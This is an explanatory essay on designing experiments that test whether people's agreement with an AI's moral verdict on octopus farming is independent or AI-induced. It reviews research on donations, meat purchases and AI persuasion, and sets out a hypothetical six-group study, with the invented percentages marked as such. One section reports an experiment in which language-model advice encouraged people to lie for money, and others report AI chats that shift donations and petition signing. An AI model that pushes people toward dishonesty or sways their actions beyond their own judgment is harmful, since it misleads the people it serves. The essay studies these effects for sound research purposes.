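Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues tested whether a philosophical argument could persuade people to give money away (*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, 2020). They told American adults that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would give to an effective charity working on global poverty. Some first read an argument, based on one by the philosopher Peter Singer, that anyone who ought to save a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to help distant children too. Others saw an emotional appeal with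 a photo of one child in need. Two groups got both appeals, and a control group got neither. The analysis included 975 people.

| What people read first | Average donation from the $100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| The emotional appeal | $45.51 |
| The argument, then the emotional appeal | $47.40 |
| The emotional appeal, then the argument | $43.94 |

The argument's effect of about $6 only just passed the team's one-tailed test, which checked only for an increase. The 95% interval, roughly calculated from the published standard errors, is about −$0.30 to $12.70. The argument also hardly changed how strongly people agreed that they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty (3.34, versus 3.28 in the control group). So people may have given more without becoming more convinced that they ought to.

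Lindauer and colleagues consider whether a demand effect could explain the donations. They reply that a charity's appeal is itself a demand, and that the useful question is which demands work when responding costs money. This is a good answer for a fundraiser, but someone studying endorsement still needs to know whether people gave because they accepted the argument or because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

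In other experiments, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022, *Engaging Charitable Giving*) found that stories consistently raised donations, but only some arguments did. Participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could choose in advance to donate part of it. *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022) describes an early result from this project. People who read a Singer-style argument gave about $4, the same as people who read a passage from a physics textbook. People who read the true story of Mamtha, a girl whose family a charity had helped free from slavery in a sand mine, gave about $1 more. Adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference.

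*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports more success with arguments chosen because they seemed promising. Among 2,161 people, those who read one of five such arguments gave about $1 more, out of a possible $10, than the control group. A second study compared 90 arguments with 8,982 participants. Arguments did better if they mentioned children or the specific effects of a donation, but addressing counterarguments didn't seem to help.

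If participants in these experiments have a 10% chance of winning, a promise of $1 costs them 10 cents on average. That is more than ticking a box costs, but some people would probably pay 10 cents to feel helpful.

Choices that cost people money can also be insensitive to the strength of the reasons for them. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that compared a recipient's own story with an argument, a set of facts and other prompts. All the prompts raised donations, and the story raised them most. The researchers then varied the facts, telling some people that the programme was highly effective and others that it had barely helped. Both groups gave about the same amount, although the first should have given more if donors had been weighing the evidence.

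*Cues Attention and Charitable Giving* suggests that even uninformative cues can change how much people give by changing which needs come to mind. If Marta donates to an octopus charity after chatting with an AI, the AI may only have reminded her of octopuses.

### Meat purchases after an ethics class

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) measured behaviour outside the laboratory in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* They studied 1,332 philosophy students at a Californian university, where some class groups discussed the ethics of eating meat and others the ethics of charitable giving. The meat groups read an article by James Rachels arguing against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video containing factory-farm footage. Singer and Cokelet predicted these students would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change.

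The researchers later obtained receipts for campus-card purchases by 495 of the students. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) repeated the study with new classes. This time every class discussed meat, and the comparison group came from outside the classes. The table covers purchases of at least $4.99, which leaves out most small snacks.

| Share of purchases containing meat | Before | After |
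|---|---|---|
| First study, meat ethics | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| First study, charity ethics | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Second study, meat ethics | 50.7% | 41.8% |
| Second study, other students | 52.0% | 53.0% |

Meat purchases fell by 6.6 points in the first study and 9.9 in the second, relative to the change in the control group. In the first, students didn't know that anyone would examine their receipts, so they had no reason to avoid meat to please the researchers. This is a great advantage over a survey, but it meant studying people's purchases without their consent. The university's ethics board approved the plan.

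The first study also included a cleaner test, but it was inconclusive because students used only a third of the $10 campus restaurant vouchers the researchers funded. In both groups, 10% of those who used a voucher bought a vegetarian or vegan item, but the true difference could have been about 6 points either way.

In the first study, students were not fully randomised, and vegetarians taught all the meat discussions. In the second, most of the teachers ate meat and purchases still fell, but the receipts covered only 113 of the students in the classes. Half the discussion groups in the second study watched the video. Meat purchases of any size fell from 30% to 21% in those groups and from 30% to 25% in the others, though the smaller drop was barely significant.

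Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Jalil and colleagues, in which economics students learned about meat's effects on the climate and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then slowly returned to about its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

All three studies found effects in the same direction, so instruction of this kind probably changes what some students buy. But the charity groups, like people who chat with an AI about gardening, had no particular reason to think about meat, so the drop combines the effect of the arguments with the effect of being made to think about meat at all.

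Behavior may also reflect peer pressure. At the end of each discussion in the second study, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teacher recalled a student standing up and announcing that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. An AI study that lets people sign a petition in front of each other would have the same problem.

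### Lying for money on an AI's advice

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested whether AI advice could change how honest people were when lying paid. Their preregistered experiment had 1,817 participants and worked like this:

1. A participant reads a short piece of advice, which encourages either honesty or lying. A person or GPT-J, a language model much weaker than today's, has written it.
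2. She rolls a die in private and reports the number.
3. The report determines her pay, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. The researchers pay a randomly chosen 10% of participants.

Nobody can tell whether a particular participant lied, but honest reports should average 3.5. A control group that received no advice averaged 3.98, so some people lied without encouragement. The other figures here are for participants who weren't told who or what had written their advice.

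| Average reported roll | AI's advice | Person's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Encouraged lying | 4.59 | 4.58 |

Advice to lie raised reports regardless of its source, while advice to be honest did not change them. Without the no-advice group, the 0.59 gap between the two kinds of AI advice could have meant that the honest advice had made people more honest.

Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie made no significant difference; their average report was 4.61. But the 95% interval includes drops of up to 0.24, which would be two fifths of the advice's effect. Participants who weren't told the source guessed it correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

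The experiment doesn't show that AI is better at corrupting people than at improving them, because participants earned money by following the advice to lie and gave it up by following the advice to be honest. The people who lied also didn't necessarily endorse lying, and some may have wanted an excuse more than a moral judgment. Among participants who knew the source of the advice, those advised to lie rated the appropriateness of inflating a report at only 34 out of 100, compared with 26 among those advised to be honest.

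### Donations and petitions after talking with an AI

Measuring whether people will give something up to act on a verdict filters out those who agree only when they have nothing to lose. It doesn't filter out AI influence, because AI can change what people do as well as what they say.

In the final experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI competed with professional canvassers to persuade people to give a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, 14.7 percentage points more than the canvassers did (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked with an AI about a real petition were 12.8 points more likely to sign it than people who had a neutral conversation.

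In the petition experiments, the AI's effects on support for a petition were also uncorrelated with its effects on signing it. A conversation may change Marta's rating a lot without making her much more likely to sign, or persuade her to sign without changing her rating much, so researchers can't substitute one measure for the other.

The chatbot's manner can affect donations too. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people divided a donation between the chatbot's charity and one they preferred. The chatbot's charity received its largest share when the chatbot was pessimistic, submissive and emotional, although the effect of pessimism was small.

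A study that measures support by signatures on a petition against octopus farms needs a control group that has not been exposed to the AI, just as a survey does. Without one, signatures that resulted from the AI's influence would be counted as independent support.

### A price for acting on the verdict

A petition shows whether people will act at one price. A price schedule shows how much they will give up. Everyone in the octopus study could face six choices between these options:

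- the researchers give $5 to a group that campaigns against octopus farms
- the participant gets some money for herself, starting at $0 and rising by $1 with each choice to $5.

Marta picks the donation when the alternative is $0, $1, $2 or $3 and takes the money at $4 and $5, so the donation is worth between $3 and $4 to her. A computer then picks one of the six choices at random, and the researchers carry out what she chose. She gains nothing by exaggerating, because if she claimed she would give up $5 and the computer picked that choice, she would lose $5 for something she values at less than $4.

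These invented results compare the two groups, with 400 people in each.

| Money given up | AI group choosing the donation | Reflection group choosing the donation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 68% | 49% | 19 points |
| $1 | 50% | 39% | 11 points |
| $2 | 36% | 30% | 6 points |
| $3 | 24% | 21% | 3 points |
| $4 | 15% | 14% | 1 point |
| $5 | 9% | 9% | 0 points |

Adding up the percentages from $1 to $5 gives the average amount people will give up, counting only whole dollars and capping amounts at $5. The average is $1.34 in the AI group and $1.13 in the reflection group. The 19-point gap at $0 is too large to be chance, but this 21-cent difference could be, because its margin of error is about 23 cents.

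In this example the AI has mostly added people who support the campaign when it costs them little or nothing. They may have agreed out of politeness, or the AI may have convinced them that octopus farming is wrong but not that it matters much. We can't tell which from the prices, which also depend on what people think of the campaign. Marta might consider octopus farming a serious wrong and still take the $4 because she doubts that the group will stop any farms or would rather spend the money on malaria nets.

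### Failing to act on a verdict

People often act against moral views they sincerely hold, which philosophers call weakness of will. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but report eating it about as often. Among the students they studied, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated only weakly (−0.13) with the share of later purchases that contained meat.

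The correlation is probably weak partly because one survey answer and a few receipts are both noisy measures. If their reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, Spearman's correction would strengthen the correlation to −0.27, which is still modest.

In the second study, students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical still bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for the others. Those who agreed may have meant what they said, but some may have been hungry and in a hurry, or thought that one sandwich makes no difference to a farm. The pledge is clearer evidence of weak will, because students who took it had said what they would do. Of the 248 who reported pledging, only 189 reported keeping the pledge.

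Researchers can separate weak will from disagreement by asking people to choose in advance. Suppose a student says that factory farming is wrong and then buys a chicken sandwich. The researchers offer her a free lunch next week and ask her to order it now. If she orders the vegetarian meal, she probably believes what she said and gave in to temptation when she bought the sandwich. If she orders chicken again, the researchers would have to ask whether she doesn't believe it or thinks that factory farming is wrong but eating the chicken is not.

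## A worked design that combines the safeguards

A single study can apply most of these tests to the octopus verdict. The study below is a hypothetical example with invented percentages.

| When | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Week −8 | Check that the AI gives a stable verdict, store it with its reasons, and prepare the opposing case |
| Week −4 | Seal the verdict and a forecast, and register the hypotheses, comparisons and exclusion rules |
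| Week −3 | Record baselines in a survey on twenty subjects |
| Week 0 | Randomly assign people to groups, show them the material and ask whether octopus farming is wrong |
| Week 8 | Ask again in a survey that looks unrelated, offer a choice between money and a donation, then debrief |

### Before the main session

The researchers first check that the AI gives a consistent verdict. They ask the question in 100 new sessions for each of several wordings, including reversed ones, and continue only if at least 95% of the answers amount to "wrong".

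The easiest version of this test is to change a few words. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as the models contradicted themselves on an identical question. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Settings can also change the result. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, and switching their reasoning mode on changed between 1% and 9% of their verdicts. The models disagreed mostly on 21 scenarios, where they agreed about as often as expected by chance. Octopus farming is probably a question of that kind, so the researchers should name the model and its settings rather than attribute the verdicts to "AI" in general.

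A model that gives consistent verdicts can still change them in conversation. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests separately whether a model's verdicts stay the same when the order of presentation changes and whether they withstand the user's premises. It reports that training models on their own moral arguments made them decisive but easily swayed. Everyone in the octopus study reads stored text, so the AI can't adapt to anyone. The drawback is that a live chat might persuade people more, or less, than a page of text does.

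Next, the researchers seal the verdict and the AI's forecast of how many people in the reflection group will say "wrong". They also register how they will interpret each pattern of results, so they can't pick an interpretation afterwards.

In the baseline survey, people tick "wrong" or "not wrong" and also give three ratings from 0 to 100, as participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* did for each policy. The average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating.

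### The six groups

A computer assigns people to groups only when they return for the main session. People who drop out after the baseline survey therefore can't make the groups differ.

| Group | What people get | Say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at once | The question alone | 40% |
| Unaided reflection | Ten minutes to think and make notes | 48% |
| Unlabelled reasons | The AI's reasons, with no source | 58% |
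| Labelled verdict | The AI's verdict and reasons, labelled as AI-written | 70% |
| Matched arguments | The same labelled text and an equally well-prepared case for farming, in random order | 54% |
| Contrary verdict | A labelled AI-written verdict that farming is not wrong, with reasons | 35% |

Everyone except the first group spends ten minutes on the question. The labels read "An AI wrote this", which is true of every text. A label reading "This AI believes that octopus farming is not wrong" would be false, because the AI's own verdict is that it is wrong.

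After the moral question, people in the unlabelled group guess who or what wrote the reasons. The researchers don't rely on asking people whether the text influenced them, because in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants rated the chatbot that tried to change their judgments no more convincing than the one that made small talk.

The study also needs several checks for automated respondents. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine AI agents through a survey 40 times each. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Agents running on downloaded models cost only electricity per survey. Written answers distinguished agents from people best, so everyone in the octopus study writes a sentence or two explaining their answer after ticking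 it. Writing first would make the "asked at once" group reflect before answering.

### How many people the study needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true difference is as large as they expect. They usually also accept a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no difference. For two percentages p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give an approximate formula for the number of people per group:

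n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from 80% power. For 40% against 48%, the formula gives (1.376 + 0.589)² / 0.08², or about 600.

| Comparison | Expected result | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled verdict and reflection | 70% and 48% | 80 |
| Labelled verdict and matched arguments | 70% and 54% | 140 |
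| Contrary verdict and reflection | 35% and 48% | 220 |
| Labelled verdict and unlabelled reasons | 70% and 58% | 250 |
| Unlabelled reasons and reflection | 58% and 48% | 390 |
| Reflection and asked at once | 48% and 40% | 600 |

Detecting the smallest gap requires 600 people in each of six groups, or 3,600 in all. Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number needed, so detecting a 4-point effect of reflection would take about 2,400 people per group. Using the same groups in several comparisons means recruiting fewer people, since six separate two-group studies would need twelve groups instead of six. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* describes this advantage of multi-group trials.

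Some people will drop out, so the researchers divide the number they need by 1 − d, where d is the share they expect to lose. *The Moral Foundations of Vaccine Passports* kept 311 of 349 British participants, or 89%, over about nine weeks. The octopus study lasts eleven weeks, and some people may resent being argued with, so a 20% allowance is safer. That means recruiting 600 / 0.8 = 750 people per group, or 4,500 for the baseline survey. Recruiting extra people preserves the sample size but doesn't correct the bias that arises if those who leave differ from those who stay.

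Baselines can reduce the number needed. For ratings on a scale, Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give

n = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.842)² / difference² × (1 − r²),

where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings and r is the correlation between first and second answers. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 393 people per group without a baseline. If r is 0.7, the last factor is 0.51, and about 200 are enough.

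A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Walters and colleagues found an average of 0.50 across 464 correlations from 20 health trials, with lower values after longer delays. At 0.50 the study would need 295 people per group, a reduction of only a quarter. The formula also doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no answers, so it is safer to keep the planned 600 than to rely on any extra precision.

### Correcting for several comparisons

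Suppose none of the six differences is real. If the researchers test each at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

The tests aren't quite independent, because four of them use the reflection group. According to *The use of complex clinical trials*, a shared control group makes it less likely that a trial produces any false positive but more likely that it produces two or more. If the reflection group happened to include too many anglers, for example, the AI's reasons and its labelled verdict would both look more persuasive than they are.

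The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With six tests, each would have to pass at 0.83%, and detecting the smallest gap would take about 930 people per group instead of 600. One of the six, the comparison between reflection and asking at once, measures the effect of thinking, not of the AI, so the researchers can register it as a secondary test at the ordinary 5% level. They can then divide the 5% among the other five tests, which gives 1% each. The most demanding of those five, which compares unlabelled reasons with reflection, then needs about 580 people per group, so 600 is enough.

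Statisticians disagree about whether this correction is necessary. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* that trials of distinct treatments needn't correct for multiple comparisons just because the treatments share a control group. That is reasonable for two unrelated drugs, but in the octopus study the researchers will combine the results into a single account of why people agreed, and one false positive could make that account wrong.

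*Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* (Lee, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) found that 33 of 90 British health trials corrected their analysis for multiple comparisons. Of 25 trials that had planned their sample size around a Bonferroni correction, only 10 used it in the analysis. Registering the method in advance makes such a change easy to spot.

Eleven of the 90 trials tested their comparisons in a fixed order, a method that usually requires researchers to stop at the first non-significant result. The method needs no extra participants, but it would suit the octopus study badly. If the researchers compared the labelled verdict with the unlabelled reasons first and found no significant difference, they would have to stop before testing whether the reasons had persuaded anyone.

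### Why one verdict isn't enough

This study tests only one verdict, however many people take part. It can show how much the AI influences opinion about octopus farming, but the AI's influence on opinion about euthanasia or tax evasion might be much larger or smaller.

Suppose the AI's influence varies between moral questions with a standard deviation of 12 points. If researchers used the 22 points from the octopus question to estimate the AI's average influence on all such questions, the 95% margin of error would be about 24 points either way. Even a million people per group would hardly reduce it, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having only one question. Spreading the same 1,200 people in the reflection and labelled groups over 40 questions, with 15 people per group for each, would reduce the margin to about 7 points, but the result for any one question would be very imprecise.

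*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) criticises psychologists for seldom allowing for this kind of variation. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks five to ten well-chosen examples are often plenty, and that researchers should show the result for each one. He reanalysed an experiment on whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret when the wrongdoing was intentional. On average they did, but only 11 of the 20 pairs of stories showed a significant effect individually. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, where people may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

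Researchers who want to know why an AI's verdicts persuade people can follow Simonsohn's advice. To estimate how much the AI influences moral opinion in general, however, they need its verdicts on dozens of questions, drawn at random from a list they wrote before seeing its answers. If they drop questions on which the AI has no stable verdict, their conclusion covers only the remaining questions.

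One study can test dozens of verdicts. Aldahoul and colleagues collected 6,072 responses from 1,523 people, with each person responding on about four topics. Hewitt and colleagues spread their participants over 144 combinations of topic, model and condition, with an average of 28 people in each.

### What different results would mean

| Pattern | Example | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection alone reaches the verdict | 40% asked at once, 68% after reflection, 70% after the labelled verdict | Most people who agree would have agreed without the AI |
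| Only reasons do | 42% after reflection, 68% after unlabelled reasons, 70% after the labelled verdict | The AI influenced people through its arguments |
| Only the label does | 42% after reflection, 43% after unlabelled reasons, 70% after the labelled verdict | People deferred, or guessed what the researchers wanted |
| An opposing case cancels the effect | 48% after reflection, 70% after the labelled verdict, 49% after matched arguments | People agreed because they had heard one side |
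| Both directions persuade equally | 48% after reflection, 70% after the labelled verdict, 26% after the contrary one | Agreement shows that the AI is persuasive and says little about the verdict |
| Agreement fades | The labelled group falls from 70% to 50%, reflection stays at 48% | The influence didn't last, because people had been polite or had forgotten the reasons |
| Words and actions part | After eight weeks, 60% of the labelled group and 48% of the reflection group say "wrong", but 30% of each give up $2 | The AI changed what people say more than what they will pay for |

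Real results will probably mix several patterns, as the invented percentages for the six groups do.

Some of the readings depend on two results being about the same, which a non-significant difference doesn't prove. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives the sample sizes needed to show that a difference is negligible. On a question that splits people about evenly, 5 percentage points is a tenth of a standard deviation, and ruling out a difference that large takes 1,713 people per group. With 600 per group, the octopus study can show only that two groups are within about 8 points of each other. When there is no other basis for deciding how small a difference must be to count as negligible, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study can reliably detect, which here is also about 8 points.

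Showing that the AI persuades people equally in both directions is harder, because the researchers have to compare two differences. With 600 people per group, they could show equality only to within about 14 points. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 4,800 people per group, which few teams could afford for a single verdict.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Asking for a baseline makes the results more precise but may also lead the study to underestimate the AI's influence. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reported six experiments and found little or no bias from asking first. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) later reported six political experiments with 13,163 Americans, run both with and without a first measurement. Asking first cut the standard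 errors by about half but shrank the measured effects by an average of 20%.

They still recommend baselines for most experiments, and the gain in precision usually justifies the bias. But shrinkage is a particular problem in a study of independent convergence because it favours the conclusion that people would have agreed anyway. Shrinking the AI's 22-point effect by a fifth would leave about 18 points. Shrinkage also means that a baseline reduces the required number of participants by less. If a baseline cuts that number to 51% but shrinks the effect by a fifth, the researchers need 0.51 / 0.8², or about 80%, of the original number.

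In the octopus study, the researchers ask the baseline question three weeks early, hoping people will forget it. Jordan and colleagues found that putting more questions between the two measurements within one survey didn't reduce the shrinkage, but they didn't test a gap of weeks. It is better to ask everyone the baseline question than to leave it out for a random quarter of people, because with 600 per group the comparison would have a margin of error of about 12 points, far too wide to reveal a 4-point bias. It would also help to report what the AI's influence would be if the baseline had shrunk it by a fifth.

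The same person can't both be unaware of the source and react to it, so the design uses separate groups for blinding and for testing the label. But the 12-point gap between the labelled and unlabelled groups still combines the effects of the label and the stated verdict. A seventh group that read the verdict and reasons without a label would separate them. If the label accounted for 6 of the 12 points, detecting its effect would take about 960 people per group.

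If the consent form mentions AI, people in the unlabelled group will also suspect that an AI wrote what they are reading. The researchers can instead state truthfully in the form that the study uses texts from various sources, which they will explain at the end.

The timing of the follow-up is also a compromise. Many people will still remember their answers after two weeks. Lasting agreement would be more impressive after a year, but by then more of the reflection group would have heard the AI's case elsewhere. With 600 people left in each group, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point gap, or 36% of the original 22 points. In the experiments on British policies, about that share of the effect remained after one month, and much less after five to ten months. Eight weeks may therefore be late for a study of this size, and researchers who mainly want to know whether any influence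 lasts would do better to follow up after four weeks.

Participants make the donation choice at the end of the eight-week survey, because making it on the first day could commit them to their answer and make the AI's influence seem to last. The choice comes late, so the researchers don't learn whether the AI changed what people would do straight after reading its case.

### A version for a small budget

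A team that can't recruit 4,500 people could keep three groups: unaided reflection, the labelled verdict and the contrary verdict. With 225 people in each, or 675 in all, the study would have 80% power to detect the 13-point effect of the contrary verdict at the 5% level, and much more power to detect the 22-point effect. Correcting for the two comparisons would raise the total to about 820. The team could drop the follow-up and the donation choice. It could still test the AI's verdict for stability, seal it and register the analysis, since these steps take little effort.

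This version can estimate how much of people's agreement depends on the AI and test whether the AI can also move people the other way. It can't show whether people were persuaded by the AI's reasons or deferred to the AI, because no group reads the reasons without the label. It also can't show whether the influence lasts or holds up against a good opposing argument.

With only 160 people, the team could still compare reflection with the labelled verdict. But the 22-point estimate would have a margin of about 15 points, and the study would no longer test whether the AI could have produced similar agreement with the opposite verdict. Dropping the reflection group instead would defeat the study's purpose.
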